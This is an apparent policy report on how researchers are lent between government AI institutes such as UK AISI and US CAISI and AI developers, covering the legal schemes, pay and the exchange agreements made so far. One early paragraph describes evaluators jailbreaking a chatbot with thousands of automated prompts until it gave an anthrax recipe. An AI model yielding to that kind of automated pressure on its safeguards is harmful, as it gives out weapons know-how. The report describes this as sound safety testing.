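# Secondments of researchers between governments, AI safety institutes and AI developers

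## What is a secondment, and why would governments and AI developers exchange researchers?

A secondment is a fixed-term loan of an employee to another organisation, with a right, or at least an expectation, of return. The organisation that lends the employee is the home employer, and the one that receives them is the host. Ministries, universities, armed forces and companies have lent staff to one another for decades. Since 2023 governments have taken up the idea for artificial intelligence (AI), where a handful of companies, the developers, train the most capable models and small government institutes test those models for dangerous abilities. Each side knows things that the other needs, and lending researchers is one way to share that knowledge, alongside documents, joint tests and ordinary recruitment. Agreements that provide for secondments do not prove that any have taken place, and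 they are much easier to find than people who have gone on one.

### Loans, hires, contracts and visits

Permanent moves, consultancy contracts and visits can resemble secondments. Someone who takes a permanent job resigns from the old one and has no right to return to it. Jade Leung, who had led the governance team at OpenAI, joined the British government's AI Security Institute as a hire, not a secondee. Under a consultancy contract, the client buys a defined piece of work, and the consultant usually stays outside the client's chain of command. A visitor comes for days or weeks and continues to do the home employer's work.

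Leave of absence is the arrangement closest to a secondment. The employer keeps the post open but has no agreement with the host organisation, and the employee signs a separate contract there. In a secondment, the two organisations agree who pays, who gives instructions and who owns the results. In practice the two arrangements can differ little. If a developer grants an engineer a year's unpaid leave to work in a ministry, and lets it be known that the job will still be there afterwards, this creates most of the same incentives as a secondment, even though the developer and the ministry have no agreement.

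Researchers can move in several directions, as in these hypothetical examples. A specialist in breaking a model's safeguards might leave the British institute for six months to join the American institute's team that studies how attackers hijack AI agents. A government chemical weapons analyst might work with the staff at a developer who decide which questions a model must refuse. An engineer who has trained large models at a developer might spend a year helping a government institute design its tests, then return to the company.

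The fourth direction is from a university or non-profit to an institute, which the United States allows under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. The act lets a federal agency borrow a professor who remains an employee of the university. In May 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, listed such assignments among the stopgaps that could add staff to the American institute, along with "details", the federal term for loans of staff between agencies. IFP considered both too piecemeal to sustain even a minimal version of the institute.

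### The British and American institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. It mainly carries out evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. A New York Times reporter watched one such test for *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Four of the institute's experts tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The institute has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. It shares such findings with the developer,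 which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had roughly 100 employees in May 2026 by the newspaper's count, but it says it has more than 100 technical staff alone and funding of £66 million a year. The government promised a further £120 million in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Despite its funding, AISI has no legal right to test models before release and does so only with developers' permission. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how fragile this arrangement proved in September 2026, when the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. A company that can withhold a model on request can presumably also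 refuse to second an engineer, or recall one.

The American counterpart also began in November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute, and later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, the standards agency in the Department of Commerce. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) grouped the two with Japan's institute as technical government bodies with a clear safety mandate and no regulatory powers. In 2026 the Trump administration, which prefers the term "super intelligence", renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most documents relevant to staff exchange predate the change and use the name CAISI.

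NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence* gives CAISI's official mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, above all in cyber attack, biology and chemical weapons. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* adds that developers frequently hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026.

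CAISI does this with a small staff and budget. Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen staff and $10 million in funding in 2024. The allocation was still $10 million a year in November 2026, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. IFP's figure for the 2026 fiscal year was about $15 million, which includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimated that the center would need at least $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan.

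Its position within government is also unsettled. At the end of September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, none of them hiring, and gave US citizenship as a condition of employment. One team still took part in a research associateship programme run through the National Academies, so researchers could join through a temporary scheme but not through an advertised job. The head of NIST is standing in as the center's director after two departures in 2026.

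In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP story also said the center had stopped publishing its research. This was slightly overstated, or soon became so, because on 24 November the center released draft guidance for comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That guidance covers methods, however, and does not replace the reports on particular models that Congress had asked about in August.

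In June, the House science committee approved a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). Until a bill like it passes, CAISI is an awkward partner for secondments, because nobody can promise a secondee what the host will look like in a year or whom it will answer to.

### What each side knows

Developers have the models and know how they made them. The New York Times reports that researchers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) do not receive information about how the top models are trained and created. AISI, however, says that working closely with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches". Companies choose what to disclose, so these accounts could both be true if developers explain parts of their practice when a particular test calls for it and withhold the rest.

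IFP finds the same imbalance in Washington. Competition keeps much of the knowledge about the most advanced models secret, and what becomes public tends to circulate among experts rather than government agencies. Policymakers are rarely briefed, and the briefings they get are "high-level and sanitized". IFP also says some questions go unanswered because nobody has the staff to work on them, such as whether the AI systems already running on the government's classified networks contain weaknesses that an attacker could exploit.

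Even with full access to a model, a tester needs skill to evaluate it well. A model's score depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software that lets it use tools or work in steps, and finding the scaffolding that brings out its full ability takes a lot of trial and error. Evaluators also have to read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, reached the answer by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty. Developers' staff do this work all the time, with far more computing power and with colleagues nearby who trained the model. A tester who had spent a year among them would probably work faster and miss less.

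Governments hold different knowledge, much of it secret by law. In the anthrax test, getting a chatbot to print a recipe is a computer science problem, but judging whether the recipe would work takes knowledge of biological weapons, which states deliberately restrict. CAISI therefore draws on the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and on the intelligence agencies. Its agreements with developers allow for testing in classified environments, and TRAINS, a task force of experts from across government, gives regular feedback on the results. AISI works with Britain's national security agencies, and its interim director in May 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. IFP advises CAISI to assign few staff to tests of general ability, at which industry already excels, and to build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks with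 the departments that have expertise in those weapons.

Governments also have public authority. Outsiders have little reason to trust a developer's favourable assessment of its own model. "Companies can’t be left to mark their own homework," Sunak told The New York Times. Developers also benefit from testing by a public body, because it makes their claims more credible and reveals faults they can fix. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

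### The pay gap

Governments would have little reason to borrow researchers if they could hire the ones they needed. AISI has hired better than one would expect given its salaries, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count its recruitment of technical talent among its successes, but pay is still a serious obstacle. Below the most senior leaders, AISI's staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000. That is almost the same as the top step of the general US federal pay scale in Washington, which was $195,200 in 2025. IFP took the US figure as the midpoint for CAISI's technical staff and argued that senior researchers would have to earn more, under special pay rules already in federal law.

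By the newspaper's account, many of AISI's staff gave up "multimillion-dollar" packages to join. Two million dollars, the least that the word can mean, is about ten times either public salary. Companies badly wanted these people, so the tenfold gap is a poor guide to the average engineer's pay. It does reflect the market for the few researchers who understand how the largest models are trained, whom an institute would most like to have.

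During a secondment, the home employer can keep paying the researcher. A government that could never match a researcher's package might therefore borrow the same person for a year at the cost of a civil service salary, or for nothing. A series of secondments would also keep an institute's knowledge of developers' methods current, because each secondee would come straight from the work. The field moves so fast that a permanent hire who left a developer in 2023 may know little about how it trains its models in 2026.

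This hopeful case for secondments assumes that people have knowledge that documents don't contain, and evidence can test that assumption. Such knowledge is usually called tacit knowledge: know-how that practitioners use but haven't written down, or can't. If reports and joint tests already convey nearly everything of value, secondments are a slow and costly way to share it.

The second expectation, that secondees will return, may divide their loyalties, whatever their contract says about whose instructions they follow. The institutes have faced doubts about their impartiality even without secondees. In 2024, Araujo and colleagues noted criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. A permanent recruit can cut ties with a company. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs AISI, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake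 after he joined, missing out on a large gain. A secondee from Anthropic could also sell shares, but would still have a job waiting there.

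## Under what contracts do exchanged researchers work?

The law that governs a secondment depends on who employs the researcher. An evaluator at the British institute, AISI, can work at OpenAI for a year under standard civil service paperwork. There is no equivalent route for evaluators at its American counterpart, CAISI, although there is one for American intelligence officers. Lawmakers and personnel departments designed secondment schemes for public servants in general, mostly before either institute existed.

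### The Intergovernmental Personnel Act

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows federal agencies to lend and borrow staff. The implementing regulations, in the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), allow exchanges with state, local and tribal governments, American universities and colleges, associations of public officials, federally funded research centres, and some non-profits that advise governments or do research for them.

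Companies, foreign governments and foreign universities are not on the list, so CAISI could borrow a professor from Stanford but not an engineer from Anthropic or an evaluator from AISI. The research centres on the list include most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, so a weapons scientist at Los Alamos could join CAISI under the act. A non-profit that tests AI models might also qualify, but the agency that wants to borrow its staff must first certify that providing such services to government is one of the non-profit's principal functions, based on its articles of incorporation, bylaws and tax status.

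The act covers people in career posts. Someone coming from outside the federal government must have held such a post for at least 90 days. GSA, the agency that manages federal property, lists government employees on temporary or term appointments as ineligible. This can exclude recently hired specialists, because agencies often hire them for fixed terms.

An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can agree to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to their home employer for at least 12 months. A federal employee may spend no more than six years of their career on such assignments. Either organisation can end the assignment at any time, with 30 days' notice where possible, and it ends automatically if the person leaves their home employer.

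The act lets the two organisations split the salary, or lets one of them pay all of it. A professor coming to CAISI could take a temporary federal appointment or stay on the university's payroll "on detail". Either way, the professor would do the agency's work and fall under federal conflict-of-interest law. A federal employee assigned to a university must afterwards serve the government for as long as the assignment lasted, or repay the agency's share of the costs, excluding salary and benefits. In return, the agency must give the employee the old job back or another at the same pay and grade. The regulations put no such duties on the professor or the university.

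US federal law has no general scheme for exchanging staff with companies. *The Benefits, Challenges and Potential of Federal Public-Private Talent Exchanges*, a study by the non-profit Partnership for Public Service, found that Congress had created only a few legal authorities for such exchanges, which left agencies "little practical opportunity" to share staff with private partners. The US Tech Force, a newer programme, employs technologists in agencies for a fixed term rather than borrowing them.

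### The defence and intelligence exchanges

Two of the exceptions belong to the national security agencies. Congress created the defence department's exchange in 2016, and the department's *Information Paper* (2025) dates the memorandum that put it into effect to July 2018. The U.S. Code's *Public-private talent exchange*, section 1599g of title 10, lets the department send employees to companies and receive company employees, if the company and the employee agree. An assignment lasts three months to two years, and the parties can renew it up to a total of four years. The department or the company can end it at any time and for any reason.

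An official who goes to a company remains an employee of the defence department, which keeps paying the salary because the law treats the placement as a regular work assignment. Before the official leaves, the department must certify that the absence will not harm its mission. Afterwards, the official must work for the government for twice as long as the assignment lasted. Anyone who breaks the agreement without good reason must repay all the expenses of the assignment.

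Company employees seconded to government stay on their company's payroll, and the company may not recover the cost through its government contracts. At least a fifth of each year's assignments must come from small businesses, a category that includes none of the leading AI developers. Visitors may not do "inherently governmental" work, meaning decisions that only public officials should take, such as committing public money. They also may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would have commercial value to their home company. An engineer on loan from one AI developer could therefore hardly work on an evaluation of a rival's unreleased model, because almost anything learned from it would have such value.

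While they are in the department, company employees count as federal employees under the criminal conflict-of-interest laws, including the rule on outside pay. Until recently they also faced the limits on former officials in section 207 of title 18. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, says in its *PPTE Fact Sheet* (2026), named after the exchange's initials, that the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year lifted those limits for this scheme. According to the department, an engineer returning to a contractor was previously barred from communicating with their former office for one to two years, and can now do so "immediately and freely". It says the old rule deterred many top experts. The change also removed one of the few protections that continued after the assignment.

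Intelligence agencies have a separate exchange law, section 3334 of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Intelligence community public-private talent exchange* (2026), which covers both for-profit and non-profit organisations. A 2024 amendment, reproduced in AGORA's *Enhancement of authority for intelligence community public-private talent exchanges*, named artificial intelligence among the fields on which exchanges should focus and raised their maximum total length from three years to five. The officer's agreement must cover the handling of classified information and forbid the use of any non-public information for the company's benefit. After returning, the officer must serve for at least as long as the assignment lasted.

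Intelligence agencies host company employees on terms similar to the defence department's, with two differences. The head of an agency can ask a visitor, in writing, to do inherently governmental work, and the limits on former officials apply to visitors after they return to their companies.

These powers have led to some exchanges, but apparently not many. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Public-Private Talent Exchange Pilot* (2022), from the office that coordinates the agencies, described a group of industry AI experts who would spend six to twelve months in government, but the first stage would only send officers out because the procedures for hosting company staff were unfinished. Federal News Network's *Intel agencies look to build skills through public-private talent exchange* reported that some officers had gone to space companies, but this doesn't show that any went to an AI developer.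 When Congress amended the law in 2024, it also asked for three annual reports recommending ways to increase the scheme's use, so it probably thought the agencies were using it too little.

Neither exchange covers CAISI, which belongs to the Department of Commerce, so its own evaluators have no clear legal route into a company. Some of the experts on its TRAINS task force do have one, because they come from defence and intelligence agencies that could send them to a developer.

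### British loans and secondments

In the UK, a "loan" moves a civil servant between government departments, while a "secondment" is a temporary move into or out of the civil service. According to *Civil Service secondments and loans*, the host department usually pays the person on loan, who works under that department's terms and conditions. The *Talent mobility guidance* (2024) gives two years as the normal limit. A government biologist could join AISI on loan, but AISI could not use a loan to send anyone to a company or a foreign institute.

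Secondments are much more flexible. The Civil Service's *Secondment Agreement*, which combines guidance with contract templates, covers moves to and from the wider public sector, charities and companies. AISI is part of a ministry, so it can use both kinds. The usual limit is again two years, which for people coming in is the longest period the Civil Service Commission allows without an open competition for the post. The civil service's nationality rules do not apply to an incoming secondee who remains employed elsewhere, although security checks do.

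An incoming secondee stays on the home employer's payroll, and the host department reimburses the employer, normally excluding bonuses. Value added tax is due on the reimbursement because, under tax law, the department is buying a service. DSIT, the science ministry that includes AISI, reimburses the employers of its part-time fellows only up to the equivalent civil service pay band. Given the gap between public and private pay, a developer that lent AISI an engineer on similar terms would cover most of a large pay package itself.

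DSIT's fellowship has brought at least one secondee into AISI. Asiya Khan, an academic at the University of Plymouth, joined the ministry's central AI risk team part-time. A reorganisation then moved her to the institute, where she worked on methods for measuring harm from AI. Another fellow, Andy Harrison, came from the defence company QinetiQ to work on data protection policy. The British rules thus allow secondments of both academics and company staff, but neither of these fellows came from a leading AI developer.

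The host department directs the secondee's work. The secondee follows the Civil Service Code and the Official Secrets Acts, and does no work for the home employer except as the agreement allows. The Business Appointment Rules may limit what the person can do for up to two years after the secondment. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2024), which invites companies to lend technologists for six to twelve months, says that people returning to their previous role will not normally need to apply for permission, because the secondment agreement should already have dealt with the risks. How carefully that agreement was drafted would matter a lot when an engineer returns to a developer whose tests they may have helped to design.

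A civil servant seconded out of government normally stays on the department's payroll, and the host refunds the cost. The host manages the daily work, but the Civil Service Code and the Business Appointment Rules still apply. Under the template, the department "will do its best" to find the civil servant a post at the same grade and location on return, but does not guarantee one.

Looser options include career breaks and second jobs. During a career break, pay and pension contributions stop, and most departments forbid other employment, with exceptions where the organisation clearly benefits. The guidance describes two staff of the Science and Technology Facilities Council, a public research body, who went to work for the satellite company Spire Global after it licensed a weather sensor developed by the council. One took a career break and the other a part-time second job. Spire's research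 director called their expertise "essential" to building the company's own skills in microwave sensing. The council-to-company transfer of know-how took place without a formal secondment, although the council already had a commercial licence with Spire.

### Seconded national experts in the European Commission

The European Commission borrows officials from member states to work beside its permanent staff. Its decision *laying down rules on the secondment to the Commission of national experts* (2008) still governs the scheme, as its *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert* (2026) confirms. The scheme covers only secondments into the Commission. An expert must have worked for the home employer for at least a year. The expert must also be a national of an EU member state, an associated European state such as Norway, or a candidate country with a staffing agreement, unless the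 Commission grants an exception.

Unlike Britain, which invites companies to lend staff, the Commission generally does not accept company employees, so that private interests do not compromise its independence. Its seconded experts normally work for a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission may also accept experts from non-profit universities and research bodies, or from publicly funded organisations that do less than half of their work in competitive markets. The commissioner for personnel can waive these conditions in exceptional cases and must report regularly on these waivers. An engineer from an AI developer could therefore join only through such a waiver.

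The home employer pays the salary, and the Commission usually adds a living allowance. The initial secondment lasts six months to two years and can be extended to four years, or six in exceptional cases. Seconded experts take instructions only from the Commission. They may not hold middle or senior management roles there, and they may never commit the Commission or negotiate for it on their own. They must avoid financial interests that could impair their independence, and they keep a duty of loyalty and discretion after they leave. Either side can end the secondment with three months' notice, and the home employer can recall the expert at once if its essential interests require it.

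The Commission turned to this scheme when it set up its AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. In a letter to the member states, Charalambous (2024), a head of unit in the Commission's personnel department, asked for 20 national experts: six technology specialists, seven lawyers and seven policy specialists. The posts were for one year, with possible extensions of up to four. The letter does not show how many experts arrived. The office has since grown to more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Even if all six technology posts were filled, national experts would be a small part of its technical workforce.

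### Guest researchers and joint research

NIST, which is CAISI's parent agency, and the US national laboratories also have arrangements for researchers to work alongside their staff without being seconded. A guest researcher at NIST works with its scientists in its laboratories, but remains employed and paid elsewhere and does not become a federal employee. The agreement covers access to the site, ownership of inventions and the treatment of confidential information. CAISI cannot borrow a British evaluator under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but NIST accepts foreign guests, so a guest agreement is the most plausible way for a British evaluator to spend several months with CAISI.

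A cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA, is a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner, such as a company. Each contributes staff, equipment or data under a written research plan. The company can also contribute money, but the laboratory cannot pay the company. The company usually gets an option to license inventions that laboratory staff make in the joint work, and the parties can withhold commercially valuable results from the public for up to five years.

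People on a joint project under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) keep their own employers, managers and ethics rules. This makes a CRADA simpler than a secondment and avoids some problems of divided loyalty. A CRADA also limits what each side can learn, because the research plan defines what they share. For example, a CAISI evaluator could work with a developer's staff on a test for cyberattack skills and never see how the company decides that a model is safe to release.

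### A government evaluator at a developer for 12 months

Suppose a government evaluator wants to spend 12 months with a developer's safety team and then return to testing models. If she works for AISI, an outward secondment would easily allow this. A defence department evaluator could use the department's talent exchange but would then owe 24 months of government service, and one from an intelligence agency would owe at least 12. CAISI could not lend an evaluator under any of these schemes. It could agree a joint project that placed her in the developer's offices, or she could ask for unpaid leave. On leave, she would still be a federal employee under the conflict-of-interest laws, and no agreement between CAISI and the company would protect her. The Commission's rules for national experts don't cover AI Office staff who want to work at a developer.

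The AISI evaluator and her two employers could start from the Civil Service template, but it is meant for ordinary secondments, and several clauses would need revising.

A civil servant seconded to an AI developer could stay on her civil service pay, with the developer reimbursing her department. If she earned £100,000, VAT at 20 per cent would bring the developer's bill to £120,000 before pension contributions and national insurance. The template also allows higher pay during the secondment, with the department's consent to any increases. The agreement should rule out shares in the developer, because the *Talent mobility guidance* treats a civil servant's stake in a host company as an actual conflict of interest. It suggests that the person stay out of decisions about the company and its competitors after returning, which would exclude an evaluator of leading AI models from most of her job.

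Under the template, intellectual property from the secondee's work belongs to the host. If an AISI researcher spent the year at a developer building a better test for dangerous capabilities, AISI could not use the test afterwards without the developer's permission. A drafting note suggests having the host grant the department a licence and lift any confidentiality terms that would prevent its use. AISI would need to insist on this before the secondment began.

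The confidentiality clause limits what a seconded researcher can share between her two employers. Neither may require her to disclose or use the other's confidential information, and her own duty of confidentiality continues after she returns. She could come back better at her work, but could not tell her colleagues how the developer trains its models unless the company agreed. The parties should therefore list what she may take back, such as general methods or faults in a particular test. They should also name the people she may tell if she discovers a serious danger, so that she does not have to rely on British whistleblowing law, which protects only some disclosures.

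The template has no clause on publication, which is a serious omission for a researcher. The Commission's rules for national experts could serve as a model. An expert must tell the head of unit before publishing anything about the EU's work, and the head has 30 working days to object on the ground that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If the head doesn't object in time, the expert may publish. A developer would probably want wider grounds for refusal, but a deadline would prevent it from blocking a paper by never replying.

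The agreement names a manager at the developer who directs her daily work. Her department can keep responsibility for her performance reviews and pay, with comments from the host. This is better here because it would be awkward for a company to set the bonus of someone who will later test its models. The agreement should also specify whether she may work on the developer's replies to AISI's own findings, and it is safest to rule this out.

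Either organisation can end the secondment early for any reason by giving notice, for which the template's example is one month. Either can also end it immediately if a conflict of interest becomes unmanageable. The agreement should specify what happens to the secondee's files and access to models when the secondment ends. The template for incoming secondees requires them to return documents, delete electronic copies and prove that they have done so. The template for outgoing secondees has no such requirement, and a developer would surely ask for one.

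The terms of her return need the most attention. She should ask for a named post, or at least a guaranteed grade, instead of the department's promise to do its best. AISI worries that she will not come back. The template bars the host from trying to recruit her during the secondment and for a period afterwards (it suggests six months), but she may still answer a general job advertisement. Unlike the American exchanges, it does not require her to work for the government after she returns. Even the American repayment rules might not keep someone a developer badly wanted, since the company could easily pay the debt.

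| Form | Who can go where | Who pays | Time limit | After the loan | Can a government evaluator go to a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Between federal agencies and universities, other US governments, research centres and some non-profits | Negotiable | 2 years, plus 2 | Federal staff serve an equal period | No |
| US defence exchange | Between the department and companies | Home employer | 2 years, up to 4 in total | Defence staff serve twice the period | Yes, from the defence department |
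| US intelligence exchange | Between the agencies and companies or non-profits | Home employer | 2 years, up to 5 in total | Intelligence staff serve at least an equal period | Yes, from an intelligence agency |
| UK loan | Between government departments | Usually the host | Usually 2 years | Return to home department | No |
| UK secondment | Between the civil service and outside organisations | Home employer, refunded by host | Usually 2 years | Civil servants return to their grade if a post exists | Yes, including from AISI |
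| Seconded national expert | From public bodies, and exceptionally others, to the Commission | Home employer, usually with a Commission allowance | 2 years, up to 4, exceptionally 6 | Continuing duty of loyalty to the EU | No |
| Guest researcher or CRADA | Outside researchers to a US laboratory, or staff of both sides on a joint project | Each person's own employer | Set by agreement | No change of post | Only for a joint project |

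## Which exchanges have AI institutes and developers agreed, and which have taken place?

Since April 2024 the British government has made at least four agreements with the United States and Canada that mention staff exchanges between AI institutes. None of the published texts names anyone who moved as a result. Britain's agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have no clause on secondments. AI institutes have secondees, but the best-documented ones came from a university and a non-profit rather than a foreign institute or a leading developer.

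### Britain and the United States

On 1 April 2024 Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of shared intentions that usually has no legal force, on behalf of their new institutes. The UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), lists five things the institutes intended to do: develop a shared approach to evaluations, test at least one publicly available model together, do joint research, share information, and "explore personnel exchanges".

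"Explore" is the weakest verb on the list. The agreement set a minimum number of joint tests, so anyone could later check whether it had been met, but the institutes could have fulfilled the clause on personnel by holding one meeting about exchanges and deciding against them. Donelan used the same phrase about exchanges when she reported the agreement to the House of Commons two weeks later, and a colleague repeated her statement in the Lords (UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024)).

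UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* made the agreement sound firmer than the government's summary did, saying it would "enable expert talent transfers". Anyone who read only that page would think the two sides had settled the matter, and might also think the moves would be permanent, since a transfer need not involve a return. The summary is the better guide because it goes through the memorandum item by item and the minister gave Parliament the same wording.

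In September 2025, during President Trump's state visit to Britain, the two governments made a stronger promise than their earlier proposal to explore the idea. They signed a Technology Prosperity Deal covering AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom lists "exchanging talent between the Institutes" among the ways for CAISI and AISI to advance their partnership. It gives no number of people, length of stay or start date, and "talent" could mean secondees, visitors or recruits.

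The deal created no legal obligations and committed no money. It would take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. Ministers were to convene a working group within six months of the deal taking effect and review progress within a year.

In December 2025 the United States suspended its technology agreement with the UK. The British side said that Washington had pushed for trade concessions in areas outside the agreement, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that the US was frustrated with British rules on food and industrial goods, and that Britain wanted to resume talks promptly. If AISI and CAISI were preparing an exchange at the time, the trade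 dispute may have delayed it. It is unclear whether the two governments have since revived the deal.

The dispute over model access in September 2026 would have made an exchange harder still. A British evaluator on secondment at CAISI during those 17 days might have been working alongside the American reviewers of new models while her own institute waited for access. CAISI would have had to exclude her from its most important work or trust her to tell her British colleagues nothing about it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the episode that AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted, and the same caution applies to any plan that relies on American goodwill to place staff.

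Neither memorandum creates a legal route for an exchange. A British evaluator would probably still have to go to CAISI as a guest researcher, and CAISI could not use the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to send anyone to London.

### Canada and Australia

Britain's agreement with Canada used more definite language than the two British-American texts and, unlike them, mentions secondments by name. In the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, published on 20 May 2024, the two countries promised to "put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* uses the same wording.

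But Canada had no institute until November 2024, so for the agreement's first six months it had nobody to lend and nowhere to host a British visitor. The agreement was more concrete about computing power. AISI would share its priority access to Britain's AI Research Resource, a publicly funded computing facility, for joint research with the Canadians. The two governments planned to settle further details as the Canadian institute developed, and to work towards a full memorandum.

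The UK and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) mentions "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities", a weaker commitment than the measures the governments had promised 29 months earlier. Press releases like this advertise cooperation, so this one would very likely have mentioned secondments if they had been running regularly. A single secondment, or a few long visits, could still have gone unreported.

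The rest of the renewal is firmer. The two countries intend to establish "regular exchanges" of information on the abilities of the most advanced models, new risks and evaluation methods. Some sensitive reporting will go through Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that links them with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Because the announcement also uses "exchange" to mean exchanges of staff, these exchanges of information are easy to mistake for evidence of secondments.

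Australia's agreement with Britain appears to contain even less about staff exchanges. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), dated 25 May, lists three aims: sharing information and expertise, joint research, and support for the international network of institutes. It does not mention staff exchanges. This is only modest evidence, because the full memorandum may contain clauses that the overview omits. Australia was still setting up its institute at the time, as Canada had been in 2024, and the British may have seen little point in promising secondments to another organisation that had barely begun to hire.

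### Japan, South Korea and the international network

In October 2025, less than six weeks after its deal with Britain, the United States signed a similar one with Japan, the *Memorandum of Cooperation, Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025). Its paragraph on CAISI and the Japanese institute closely follows the British one. Both provide for a "shared mission", work on measurement and industry standards, and a better understanding of advanced models. The Japanese paragraph ends with the use of AI in particular sectors, "to drive continued AI adoption", rather than with the exchange of talent, as the British one does.

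The drafters evidently worked from a common template, so somebody probably chose to add the reference to talent to the British version. That suggests real interest in exchanges between AISI and CAISI in 2025, although the texts don't show which side wanted them.

Asia Business Daily (2025) reported that the United States and South Korea had agreed to expand "basic research and personnel exchanges", but this pledge concerned scientific cooperation in general and could be met without exchanging any AI evaluators. On the AI institutes, MeriTalk's *US Signs Tech Prosperity Deals With Japan, South Korea* reported that CAISI would work with its Korean counterpart to align global standards and expand AI education programmes.

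The international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They first met in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 they agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain now coordinates it. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), the members run joint tests, share evaluation methods and hold directors' meetings, and in February 2026 they published a document on where they agree and disagree about evaluation. The report does not list lending staff among the network's activities.

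Singapore hosts a challenge in red teaming, the practice of attacking an AI system to find its faults. The Japanese institute took part in January 2026 and brought private security companies from Japan to learn the techniques. The institute's staff have also taught on training courses run with a cybersecurity centre for South-East Asian countries. These visits let evaluators from different countries meet and compare methods, but they are not secondments, because nobody spends months working inside another institute.

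### Seconded staff at Japan's institute

The Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) has given the clearest official statement about secondees at any of these institutes. In a presentation dated August 2025, it described its secretariat as including "many seconded personnel from government and private companies". It did not say how many there were, name the companies, or explain how long secondees stay or who pays them.

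The structure of Japan's institute lends itself to borrowing staff. Twelve ministries and agencies take part, along with five related organisations, including the research institute RIKEN and the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which houses the secretariat. The institute calls itself a "virtual organization" and had only about 30 full-time and part-time staff in March 2026. It estimated that CAISI had about 60 and AISI about 200. Its "many" secondees can therefore hardly number more than a couple of dozen.

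The Japan AI Safety Institute (2026) lists Akiko Murakami as its executive director since 2024 and as a current executive vice president and chief data officer of Sompo Holdings, an insurance group. She holds both posts at once, so she is not a secondee in the usual sense. Sompo is not one of the companies that build the most advanced models.

The July 2026 presentation does not mention secondees, and it shows three teams where the earlier one showed six. These differences may reflect a change in the institute's staffing or just a shortened slide.

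Secondees will probably remain important to the institute, though. In December 2025 the Japanese cabinet adopted a plan to expand it immediately to about twice its size, but the institute reports that a shortage of AI specialists and restrictions on the treatment of civil servants make recruitment difficult. Drawing on so many organisations also makes it hard to respond quickly, according to the institute, because it has to operate under different information management policies and several layers of governance.

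Japan therefore provides good evidence that an AI institute can run partly on seconded staff, but little evidence about exchanges with foreign institutes or leading developers. Without the companies' names, outsiders cannot tell whether the secondees include people who have trained large models or are mainly people who use them.

### Agreements with developers

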